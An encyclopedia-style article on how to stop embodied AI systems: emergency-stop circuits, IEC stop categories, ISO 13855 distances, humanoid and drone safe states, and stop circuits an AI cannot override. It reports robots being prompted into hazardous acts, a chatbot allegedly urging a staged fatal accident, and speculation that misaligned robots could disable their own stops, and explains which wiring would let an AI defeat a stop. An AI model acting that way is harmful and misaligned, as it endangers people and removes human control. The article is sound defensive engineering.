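# Physical off-switches and access restriction for embodied AI

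## What it takes to stop a machine that acts in the world

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine. Examples include robot arms, humanoids, drones, driverless cars, and factory or power station equipment run by an AI system. An off-switch, or kill switch, is any means by which people can halt such a system, whatever it is doing.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term "embodied AI" for systems whose learned intelligence works in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, which excludes a welding arm that repeats a fixed program. The distinction matters for stopping a machine, although Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, admit that the label is partly a marketing technique. Engineers could map the path of a preprogrammed arm and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it, as Barez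 (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue*. A robot that works out its own plan for cleaning up a spill in an unfamiliar kitchen has no predetermined path to fence off.

### Emergency stop, safe state, fail-safe

An emergency stop is a manually operated function that halts a machine's hazardous motion and overrides its other commands. According to the manual for ABB's IRB 6400R robot arm, the stop also removes drive power from the motors and brings every moving part to rest. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) requires the stop to hold until a person deliberately releases the device. Releasing it only permits a restart, and someone must inspect the machine to find out why the stop went off before the restart. ABB also treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them.

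Under a European Commission text, these devices should stop hazardous functions "as quickly as possible, without creating any further risks". The second requirement is harder to meet, because cutting the power does not always put a machine in a safe state, in which it can do no further harm. In July 2026, driverless Waymo taxis idled in San Francisco's holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A humanoid needs power to stay on its feet and may fall without it. The latest model from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, likens this to cowering, but kneeling also means the heavy machine has a much shorter distance to fall.

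Fail-safe equipment goes to its safe state when a wire breaks, a signal is lost or the power fails. In a common example, an electric current holds a brake open against springs, which close it if the current fails.

### From command to motion

*Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own control system, describes three layers of software that turn a request such as "carry the bowls to the counter" into motor commands. The top layer works slowly, interpreting the scene and the request and setting goals. The middle layer combines those goals with camera images and touch to produce target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the actuators, the motors that move the joints, 1,000 times a second. The motor drive, which is power electronics, then feeds current from the battery to the motor, which moves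 the arm.

People can break this chain in several places, and what the machine does next depends on where they break it.

The highest place to stop the machine is at the AI model itself, or at the network link to it if the model runs in a data centre. In one test in *vla.cpp* (2026), a study of software for running robot models, an industrial arm received its movements in batches of 25, carried them out at 20 per second and then waited for the next batch. If the link fails, such an arm stops by itself, but only after finishing the movements it has already received, which can take up to 1.25 seconds. A gripper moving at one metre per second would travel 1.25 metres in that time.

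Waiting slows the robot, however. In the same test, the round trip took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on the computer that served the model, and the arm's effective pace fell from 17.7 actions per second to 5.0. Developers therefore have good reason to build robots that do not wait. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, split a model in two. The large part, in the cloud, works out what to do. A small part on the robot combines the latest message from the cloud with the current camera image and acts at once, however old the message is. In simulation, with delays of up to 40 control steps, the robot still completed 64 to 78 per cent of its tasks, while the best rival method completed at most 6.4 per cent. A real arm with a full second of added delay succeeded in 15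 of 20 trials. The tests covered late messages rather than a dead link, but the control loop described in the paper has no step that halts the robot when messages stop. Cutting the network would not stop such a machine unless someone had added a loss-of-signal stop, a rule that the machine halts when an expected signal no longer arrives.

Some robots have no link to cut. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which came out in July 2026, runs entirely on the robot.

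The next place to stop the robot is inside it, between the model and the controller beneath it. A model of this type outputs only numbers, which the controller can block while keeping the robot upright. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends such low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion, along with safety mechanisms in the hardware. Stopping the robot this way is gentle, but it depends on the controller's software. In Figure's humanoid, the bottom layer is a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so a stop that ran through that layer would also depend on learned behaviour.

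At a lower level, a switch can block the drive or cut power to the motors. The emergency stop works at this level and doesn't depend on software, but the machine may fall or drop its load. The last level is the energy source: the battery, the charger or the mains.

Feng and colleagues similarly divide embodied systems into cloud, decision, system software and physical layers, and they call the physical layer the last line of defence against harm. They also warn that the boundaries between layers are logical and not always physical. An interface that looks like an obvious cut point on a diagram may therefore have no physical connection to unplug.

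Unlike these, some stops rely on the AI to carry them out. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that detects people nearby and safely stops the robot if someone comes too close. This will probably prevent more injuries than the red button, but it works only if the model notices the person and responds correctly. Barez wants safety layers, including a physical emergency brake, that work even when the AI is wrong.

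### Four reasons to stop

Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a robot in China that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. The emergency stop is meant for mishaps like this. Anyone nearby can see that something has gone wrong, and a machine that is simply faulty won't systematically prevent them from reaching the button.

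A human hijacker takes away both of those advantages. The robot may appear to be working normally, and the person closest to the button may be the one misdirecting the robot. Barez and colleagues used only text prompts to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the same systems readily rejected openly malicious commands. To protect against hijacking, the stop has to be out of reach of the hijacker's instructions, and someone else has to be able to use it.

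A robot whose AI pursues something its operators did not intend could interfere with its own stop button. A humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The short report attributes the kick to an apparent malfunction, and there is no sign of another cause, but a robot could do the same thing in pursuit of a goal. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, expect that advanced robots with access to their own hardware could alter it and remove their guardrails, which would make any safety device mounted on the robot harder to protect. They present this as an intuition. Perlo and colleagues classify misaligned behaviour as accidental harm, alongside hardware malfunctions. That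 classification may be adequate for judging liability, but it is inadequate for designing a stop, because a capable AI might adapt to the stop, whereas a malfunction does not.

The remaining reason is that many machines can fail together. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and soon suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police knew of no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos in which some of the stationary cars had been hit from behind. A stop button in each car would not have helped, because the cars had already stopped. If a shared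 failure had instead kept 100 cars driving, each button would have stopped only one of them.

### Why a body matters

A chatbot that comes up with a harmful plan still needs somebody to carry it out. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, calls this the human bottleneck. It cites a pending lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini, which allegedly gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would eliminate a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. The man waited for the truck, gave up and went home. The institute argues that this bottleneck would not have existed if a capable robot had been in his place.

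When an AI depends on a person to carry out its instructions, that person can stop it by refusing, asking a colleague or losing patience. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it disappears when a model's output controls motors directly, so engineers have to build a deliberate replacement.

The institute acknowledges that Gemini's alleged behaviour grew out of a long conversation with a person, and it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals without such a conversation. It also concedes that today's leading AI systems could more easily get people to do things than control a robot. Models for robots typically succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts on controlled benchmarks, so the argument is largely about where the industry is heading. The industry has already raised more than $18.7 billion. The argument applies sooner to cars and drones, which don't need skilful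 hands.

Having a body arguably makes AI easier to stop. A robot is in one place, people can see it, and it soon runs short of power, whereas copies of a language model can run unseen in several data centres at once. ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue robot made by the Californian company Satyress, stands more than six feet tall and carries chainsaw attachments. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that the company advertises fail-safe brakes, locking pins and parts that people can damage to stop it, and mentions that the robot has trouble with ordinary doorways. Barez notes that the humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds did so on a pre-mapped track with a support crew behind it.

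All this holds for a single machine in front of somebody who knows how to stop it, but it holds less well as robots spread. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, observes that robots are moving into restaurants, farming and deliveries, where workers have little experience with them. A robot that computes on board cannot be stopped from the data centre, yet the Physical AI Safety Institute points out that one compromised model or update channel can affect many robots at once. The Waymo cars did run out of power, but nobody chose when or where.

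### From milliseconds to years

Because machines can run short of power, a second way to limit them is resource restriction. An off-switch halts a machine that is running now, while a resource restriction limits how long machines can run, or how many there can be, by controlling the electricity, materials, parts or water they depend on. The two measures differ most in speed. The first two rows of the table rest on published figures, and the rest are rough orders of magnitude.

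| Time to take effect | Measure | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds, plus braking | Block the motor drive or cut its power | Figure's humanoid receives new actuator commands every millisecond; moving parts then need time to come to rest |
| About a second, or no effect | Cut the link to a remote model | The arm in *vla.cpp* holds up to 1.25 seconds of movements; the design by Peng and colleagues does not wait for the link |
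| Minutes to hours | Halt a fleet remotely, or stop recharging it | The state of the network; the charge left in the batteries |
| Days to weeks | Send people to each machine | The number of sites |
| Months to years | Withhold parts, minerals or new power connections | Existing stocks, and how fast machines wear out |

Alt and colleagues expect that shutting down a deployed fleet may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes in person, which limits how fast anyone can intervene. The alternative, a permanent network connection to every robot, creates security and privacy risks. Measures for stopping or restricting robots remotely, including those from the research organisation RAND, have to weigh these risks against the delay of in-person visits.

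Fast measures, such as emergency stops, and slow ones, such as embargoes on motor parts, cannot replace each other. An embargo does not protect a worker in the path of a swinging arm, and an emergency stop does not limit a fleet that grows by thousands of machines a month. Cutting the mains can act quickly or slowly, because it can halt a plugged-in production line at once while battery-powered robots in the same building keep working until they run flat. Slow measures leave time to debate whether to use them and, where legislation does not specify, who may order them. Fast measures do not, so the machine's designer has to decide beforehand what state it should stop in. The state chosen for an arm bolted to the floor is unsuitable for a humanoid on a staircase or a car on a motorway.

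## Deciding what a safe stop is for each kind of machine

Engineers choose a machine's safe state through a hazard analysis. For each situation the machine operates in, they ask what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how badly. Feng and colleagues describe this analysis and a second step, grading how reliable each safety function has to be, as the core of functional safety, the engineering tradition behind the robot standard ISO 10218.

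When engineers analyze a stop function, much of their work is determining where the machine's energy will go. Cutting the power ends the supply but leaves the energy already stored in, for example, a moving arm, a raised load or a pressurized hydraulic hose. Some industrial processes store so much energy that operators cannot simply halt them.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, and friction or mechanical brakes bring the machine to rest without control over its path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and lose power once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on so the motors can hold their position.

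The risk assessment determines which stop category a machine needs, but an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual that restates the European edition of the standard.

Category 2 is ruled out because it leaves the motors powered, so the machine stands still only as long as its drives and software keep it still. A fault or a stray command could move it while someone is reaching in to free a trapped colleague. Category 2 is better suited to pauses in production, when the machine will soon resume and nobody needs to touch it.

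Of the two remaining categories, category 1 is sometimes faster than category 0. A heavy saw blade may coast for a minute after its power is cut, whereas its motor could brake it in a few seconds. The drawback of category 1 is that the controller keeps driving the motors for those few seconds, and the controller may be what has gone wrong.

### A fenced arm

When a typical industrial arm loses power, springs clamp the brakes on its joints. The arm stops quickly but may leave its programmed path and hit a fixture or the part it is working on. If a fence keeps people out, a collision would damage only equipment, so a category 0 stop is acceptable. A category 1 stop is usually better because the arm stays on its path as it slows and its mechanical brakes last longer.

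People still need an opening in the fence to load parts. A light curtain or scanner at the opening detects anyone who enters and triggers the stop, and it has to be far enough from the arm that the arm is at rest before the person gets there. Engineers have long calculated this separation distance, S, with the formula

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the arm is at rest, and C is how far the person can reach past the sensor before it responds. For a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a stopping time of 0.6 s and an outstretched arm of 850 mm,

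S = 1,600 × 0.6 + 850 = 960 + 850 = 1,810 mm.

The current edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024, adds a term to the formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula in simplified notation as S = K × T + D + Z. D is the reaching distance, which replaces C, and Z is a supplement for such things as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use. According to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers' association, the walking speed has not changed, and the reaching distance is still 850 mm for sensors that can only detect objects larger than 55 mm. The 1,810 mm therefore does not include Z.

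In DGUV's example of a camera system above a robot, Z is 120 mm, made up of 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position and 70 mm for the smallest object the system can detect. With that supplement, the fenced arm needs a distance of 1,930 mm. A finer sensor that can detect 55 mm objects would typically notice an arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm and hand could get past it undetected. This reduces the reaching distance to 388 mm and the total to 1,453 mm. The shorter distance saves floor space and should also reduce unwanted stops, which DGUV warns give workers an incentive to tamper with the equipment when they are frequent.

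The stopping time matters as much as the sensor. T combines the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance, and anyone who measures it must use the longest of ten measurements. Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm to the distance required between the sensor and the hazard. If a stop had to wait for a cloud-controlled arm to finish 1.25 seconds of stored movements, as in the *vla.cpp* test, the sensor would have to be two metres farther away.

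The 2024 edition also deals with machines that move towards people. Suppose a mobile robot travelling at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to respond and then brakes for 0.5 s at 2 m/s². It covers 100 mm before braking and 250 mm while braking, so the separation distance grows by 350 mm.

These distances assume a fairly orderly workplace. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards a machine, and it applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. A robot in a shop or a home will encounter running children. The standard also excludes gravity falls, which are the main danger in several of the cases that follow.

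### An arm holding a load

If the same arm is carrying an engine block, a category 0 stop can make it drop the block. The brakes hold the joints, but a magnetic gripper lets go when its current fails, and a vacuum gripper lets go soon after losing power unless it has a reserve. A gripper held closed by springs keeps its grip, though a violent stop may still swing the load or tear it loose. A category 1 stop is better here, with the gripper powered separately from the joints. The emergency-stop rule allows this because it requires removing power from actuators that can cause a hazard, and here the hazard comes from switching the gripper off.

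How the arm brakes also matters. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator designed to take orders from a language model, and withdrew its permission to dump soil while it was working. In one version, the controller ordered every joint to hold its position at that instant. When stopped this way in mid-swing with a full bucket, the machine overshot, swung back and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle, and the swing motor reached 102 per cent of its nominal torque limit. In another version, the controller calculated a smooth braking curve and curled the bucket inwards to retain the soil. The machine then settled within 2.1 seconds, and the motor peaked at 74 per cent of the limit.

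Once the bucket was tipping, freezing worked better. At most 0.24 cubic metres of soil then fell on the forbidden site, compared with 0.33 for the planned stop and 1.23 with no intervention. An excavator therefore needs different stops for swinging and for dumping. The simulation makes the planned stop look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the simulated machine stood still while the software calculated the braking curve, and a real one would keep moving. Both stops were in effect category 2, with the hydraulics live throughout, so neither could serve as the emergency stop.

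### A humanoid

Consider a 60 kg humanoid standing still, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. It has no energy of motion, but its height gives it potential energy of

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 J,

which is what a 60 kg sack has on a kitchen worktop. The robot stays up only because its motors constantly correct its balance.

Without those corrections it behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. The time scale on which such a pendulum topples depends only on its height:

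τ = √(h/g) = √(0.9/9.81) ≈ 0.3 s.

Once the robot starts to fall, its lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds. If its joints lock when it loses power, a robot leaning by one degree takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the floor, and one leaning by five degrees takes 1.1 seconds. If its knees fold instead, it falls faster. The limiting case is free fall from 0.9 m, which takes 0.43 seconds and ends at about 4 m/s.

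When cutting the power makes a stationary robot fall, a person beside it has very little time to move. The person who pressed the button may well be the closest to it.

A category 1 stop, in which the robot lowers itself before losing power, is better. If kneeling brings its centre of mass down to 0.5 m, about 290 J of potential energy remains, and sitting or lying down removes more. Agility Robotics' robot already kneels when it meets a person, which is the first half of such a stop.

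The right choice changes with what the robot is doing. A hazard analysis for a warehouse humanoid might produce a list like this one:

| Situation | Effect of cutting power at once | Better stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging from a gantry or sitting in a charging cradle | None | Cut power (category 0) |
| Standing or walking on a clear floor | The robot falls, in any direction | Kneel, then cut power (category 1) |
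| Carrying a box | The robot and the box fall | Put the box down or hold it close, kneel, then cut power (category 1) |
| Climbing stairs | The robot falls onto anyone below | Hold still with power on until someone secures it (category 2) |
| Gripping a person's arm | The robot may pull the person down with it | Let go and stand still with power on (category 2) |

The last two rows conflict with the rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A robot that works on stairs would need a way to sit down, or to lock itself to a handrail, before its emergency stop could remove the power safely. Otherwise, the sensible choice is to keep the robot off the stairs.

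### Drones and driverless cars

A multirotor drone falls if it loses power. Ignoring air resistance, a 2 kg drone falling from 50 m hits the ground after 3.2 seconds at about 31 m/s, with 980 J from the fall alone. That is nearly twice the energy of the humanoid, which weighs thirty times as much. If the drone was flying forwards at 10 m/s, it lands about 32 m further on, perhaps among people who were not underneath it when it lost power.

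For a drone, hovering amounts to a category 2 stop that lasts until the battery runs down. Landing under control on clear ground and then switching off the motors corresponds to category 1 and is usually better. Cutting power in the air is still useful if the drone is over an empty field and heading for a crowd. The safe state therefore depends on the ground below as well as on the aircraft, so somebody has to give the drone a map of acceptable landing places before takeoff.

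For a car, it matters which power is cut. A driverless car that lost all power at motorway speed (30 m/s), including the supply to its steering and computer, would roll on without steering. If it lost only the drive motor, it could still steer and brake as it coasted. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² would stop it in 10 seconds and 150 m, but leave it standing in a traffic lane. Drivers ran into some of the stationary taxis in Wuhan, so a stop in a traffic lane is a poor safe state even when the car brakes smoothly.

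Road-vehicle engineers speak of a minimal risk condition instead of a stop category. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) points out that the concept accounts for the risk of stopping as well as the risk of carrying on. On a motorway, it is generally better to steer onto the hard shoulder, brake, apply the parking brake and only then disconnect the drive motor. The hazard lights and the radio link should stay powered so that other drivers can see the car and its operator can arrange to move it.

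### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, spells out safety-function requirements that the old text only implied. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into production cells. The final draft of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), has separate clauses for three stopping functions. A person triggers the emergency stop, a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers the protective stop, and the normal stop ends ordinary work.

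According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the European Union made both parts harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to stopping. Eide and Holt cite its requirement that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", which they distinguish from immediate deactivation regardless of circumstances.

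Safety standards leave a gap for robots that have to balance. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots but does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO is developing a standard to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs, wheels or something else. It is still a committee draft under consultation, so nobody can yet certify a humanoid against it. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on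 a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them, so the standard may never prescribe one particular stop for a humanoid.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover household robots, drones or road vehicles. A second part, on integrating balancing robots into a workplace, is to follow. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind advances in the technology. For now, manufacturers of humanoids have to justify their choice of safe state largely from their own hazard analysis.

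### Exit states approved in advance

Sometimes an operator wants to stop a robot that is neither broken nor about to hurt anyone, perhaps because a work order has expired or the operator has lost confidence in the AI. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) treats this withdrawal of authorization separately from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorized. Stopping at once may still be dangerous, since an action that ends halfway can leave a load in the air or a valve half open.

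Gill-Lakhowal proposes that engineering teams define approved exit states beforehand, so that a robot that loses its authorization has a planned way to end its task. Factories may already have some of these states from PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, from ISA-88, a standard for batch production, or from the positions that valves take when they lose power. The team still has to check that these states cover everything the robot does. It tests the result by withdrawing authorization at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. It also records how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had at each point along the way.

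Eide and Holt set out a similar scheme in more detail. Their example is a robot that loses its authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, where stopping on the spot could cause the very injury that the rules exist to prevent. The robot goes through up to five stages:

1. It switches to a fallback mode with reduced capabilities.
2. It slows down and gives up any autonomy it does not need to finish the movement.
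3. It continues to a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over.
5. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.

A category 0 stop remains available outside this sequence for collisions, excessive force or a sudden departure from the permitted area.

Each extra behaviour before power-off gives a faulty controller another chance to keep acting. Finishing the movement protects the patient if the controller is working properly, but if it is faulty or a hijacker is directing it, the same stages keep the motors live for longer while the machine has a person in its arms. The operator may not know whether the controller is working properly.

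Eide and Holt leave much of this objection unanswered. They set no time limits for the individual stages, and they leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function. If it does, engineers would have to prove that it works reliably. They acknowledge that false monitoring signals could force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem. They have not tested the scheme, even in simulation.

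The objection is strongest where cutting power does no harm. A fenced arm with an empty gripper gains almost nothing from a five-stage exit, so its power should be cut immediately. A standing humanoid will fall if its power is cut immediately, whereas a controller fault is only a possibility, so an exit is probably justified if it is short and does not depend on the AI model. The low-level controller can carry out the same fixed movement every time, while a separate timer cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. If hardware also limits the robot's travel speed to 0.25 m/s, a faulty controller can move it at most half a metre before the power is cut.

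A robot holding a patient needs arms that lock mechanically when it loses power, as well as a timer. One machine may therefore need several ways to stop, and RAND has ranked such shutdown modes. Whichever mode the engineers approve, the timer must be in a stop circuit that the AI cannot override, or a faulty controller could extend its own deadline.

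## Building a stop circuit that the AI cannot override

Any part of a robot's control system, including the AI model, the motion software and the network link, can fail or come under the wrong person's control, so stopping the robot must not depend on any of them. Engineers achieve this with a safety channel, which is a set of sensors, logic and power switches that can stop the robot independently of its controller.

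The central requirement for embodied AI is that the stop circuit must not include anything the AI can write to. This excludes the AI's own software, every network it uses, and the power management that controls which parts of the robot receive current. The AI may request a stop, but it must not be able to prevent, delay or cancel one.

### From the button to the motor

The usual circuit begins with a red button on a yellow background. The button has two normally closed contacts, which conduct current until someone presses it. Each contact is wired in its own loop to a safety relay, which keeps its outputs on only while current flows in both loops. Larger machines use a safety controller, which does the same job with software on duplicate processors and can handle many buttons, doors and light curtains.

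The outputs go to the motor drives. A drive turns a motor by switching the current in its windings on and off in a precise pattern, thousands of times a second. Safe Torque Off (STO) is a hardware function that blocks these switching pulses. The drive stays connected to its supply, but without the pulses it cannot keep the motor turning. Even if two of the drive's power transistors failed, a typical robot motor with four pairs of magnetic poles would jerk by at most an eighth of a turn, which a 100:1 gearbox would reduce to less than half a degree at the joint.

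Safe torque off (STO) cuts a joint's motor torque but doesn't hold the joint in place. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, warns that gravity can pull down an unbraked vertical axis even after its compressed air has been safely shut off. The safety relay therefore also has to cut the current that holds the spring-applied brakes open. If the motion software controlled the brakes instead, an arm could lose torque and fall.

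When someone presses the button, this happens:

1. The button's plunger forces both contacts apart. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015) calls for this "direct opening action", in which the push of the hand, and not a spring, separates the contacts.
2. Current stops in both loops, and the safety relay switches off its outputs.
3. The drives' STO inputs lose their voltage and the switching pulses end. The brakes lose their current and clamp.
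4. The button latches, so the circuit stays open after the person lets go.

A category 1 stop, which brakes the machine before cutting power, needs a delay between steps 2 and 3. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a circuit in which the drive slows the motor while a capacitor keeps a relay energized. When the capacitor runs down, the relay drops out and triggers STO, whether or not the drive has finished braking. A similar software-free timer could enforce the deadline for a humanoid to kneel.

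A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button, because both stop the current. If only one loop breaks, the relay still switches off and stays off until someone repairs the loop.

A short circuit is more dangerous. If a forklift crushes the cable and two conductors touch, current may bypass the open contact, which then has no effect. *Safety Function STO*, a drive manual, shows wiring in which such a short blows a fuse and removes the voltage from the STO inputs. Many safety relays instead send brief test pulses down each loop and switch off if a pulse appears in the wrong loop.

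Contacts can also weld shut when too much current passes through them, so each output of the safety relay runs through two contacts in series, each belonging to a separate internal relay. If one welds, the other still opens and the machine stops. But without a further check, the machine would restart with only one working contact, and nobody would know until that one welded too.

Force-guided relays can detect a welded contact. As the magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2005) explains, a rigid link joins all the contacts in such a relay, so none of them can move if one sticks. One of them is a monitoring contact that closes only when the others open. If another contact welds shut, the monitoring contact cannot close, and the safety relay blocks the next start. Similarly, an example circuit from Siemens allows a restart only when both button contacts are closed and both contactors (the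 heavy-duty relays that feed the motor) are open.

Restarting should require a deliberate action by a person. *Manual reset function*, which quotes the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, describes a separate, manually operated reset that works only if all the safety functions are working, and that does not itself cause motion. A jammed reset switch could defeat this requirement, so *Case examples*, a guide to programming a safety controller, recommends a reset that takes effect only when the switch goes on and then off.

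When an AI controls the machine, the reset needs as much protection as the stop, because an AI that can send a reset over the network can undo a stop. A key switch placed outside the robot's reach, at a spot with a clear view of the danger zone, avoids this problem.

### Telling an independent circuit from an imitation

Agilent's *Stopping the robot in an emergency* describes two ways to stop a laboratory robot. A Stop command in the software ends a run, and a red button on a pendant cuts the robot's power. Both are useful, but problems arise when a manufacturer fits a red button that only ends the run and leaves the robot powered.

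| Part of the stop path | Independent circuit | Circuit through the AI's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Two normally closed contacts, wired to a safety relay | One contact, wired to an input on the AI's computer |
| Logic | A relay, or a safety controller that the AI cannot reprogram | A program on the AI's computer |
| Motors | The relay switches off the STO inputs | The computer sends the drives a stop message |
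| Brakes | The relay cuts their current | The motion software applies them |
| If the computer freezes | The button still works | The button may do nothing |
| Restart | A person uses a reset switch | The software can resume |

A robot whose AI can override the stop circuit looks identical from the outside to one whose AI cannot, and both will stop in a demonstration. An inspector has to start with the wiring diagram, tracing the path from the button to the motor and checking who or what can change each component's program, settings or power supply. The safety relay can send the AI's computer a signal that the robot has stopped, provided the connection carries nothing back to the relay. The computer should receive this signal because otherwise it may command a sudden movement at restart.

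Next, the inspector tests the robot while it hangs from a gantry. The inspector sets the AI's computer to command a slow, continuous movement and ignore any stop message, then presses the stop button. If the circuit is independent, the motors lose torque while the computer is still sending commands. The inspector also disconnects the stop circuit's wires one at a time, and each disconnection should stop the robot. Finally, the inspector tries to restart the robot from the software while the button is still latched.

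Some designs combine features of both columns. In the capacitor circuit, one contact of the emergency-stop button goes to an ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer without special safety features, and the other goes to relays. Either path can stop the drive. Hauke and colleagues calculate that the circuit reaches the second-highest of the standard's five reliability grades.

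If an AI could rewrite the PLC's program, the relays would still trigger STO, so the AI could not block the stop by itself. But the PLC also applies the brake and checks whether the relays have dropped out. An altered program might let a raised load sink after a stop, and a welded relay could go unnoticed until somebody needed it. The circuit is sound for an ordinary machine, but a robot whose AI can access the PLC needs a protected safety controller instead.

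Ordinary software can share a controller with safety functions only under strict rules. Hauke and colleagues do not allow it to overwrite a safety signal, and they do not allow programmers to combine ordinary and safety signals with a logical OR. With OR, the machine can move when either the safety channel or the ordinary program permits it, so the ordinary program can keep it moving through a stop. An AI's signals should instead be combined with the safety signal by a logical AND, which lets the AI add stops but not override them.

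Many factories also send safety signals over the same network as other data. Check codes and time limits ensure that a lost, late or garbled message stops the machine. These checks typically protect against accidents but not against a computer that can produce valid codes, so a robot whose AI uses the network should have a separate stop wire.

Power management needs the same scrutiny. Letting the AI switch off the safety relay's supply doesn't violate the principle, because doing so can only cause a stop. But if the AI can power the brake coils or the STO inputs from another supply, it can undo a stop.

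### Watchdogs, enabling devices and wireless buttons

A watchdog is a timer that the controller has to restart at short intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. If the controller freezes, the timer runs out and switches off the motors. According to *Case examples*, a safety controller similarly turns off its outputs to the safety relays when self-diagnosis finds an error, regardless of the program, and keeps them off until a reset.

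A watchdog timer is cheap and catches a common fault, but it shows only that a program is running. An AI that is pursuing the wrong goal or following a hijacker's instructions can still restart the timer on time.

An enabling device, or dead-man switch, lets the machine move only while a person holds the switch. The usual type has three positions. Holding it lightly in the middle position permits motion, while letting go or squeezing hard stops the machine, because a frightened person may do either.

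Technicians use these devices when they have to work inside the fence. DGUV notes that cutting off energy to the motors is the simplest protection but often impossible, because some faults can be cleared only while the machine runs. Hauke and colleagues describe a related arrangement for a machine with its guard open. A person presses an inching button to move the machine slowly while two separate sensors measure the motor's speed. Each channel of a safety controller compares the speed with a limit, and the controller halts the drive if it exceeds that limit.

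A switch that someone must hold down for the robot to run is probably the best protection available when testing a new AI model on a robot, because nobody has to recognize misbehaviour and then reach for a button. It is useless for a robot meant to work unattended. Even under supervision, someone who has to hold a switch all day will be tempted to tape it down.

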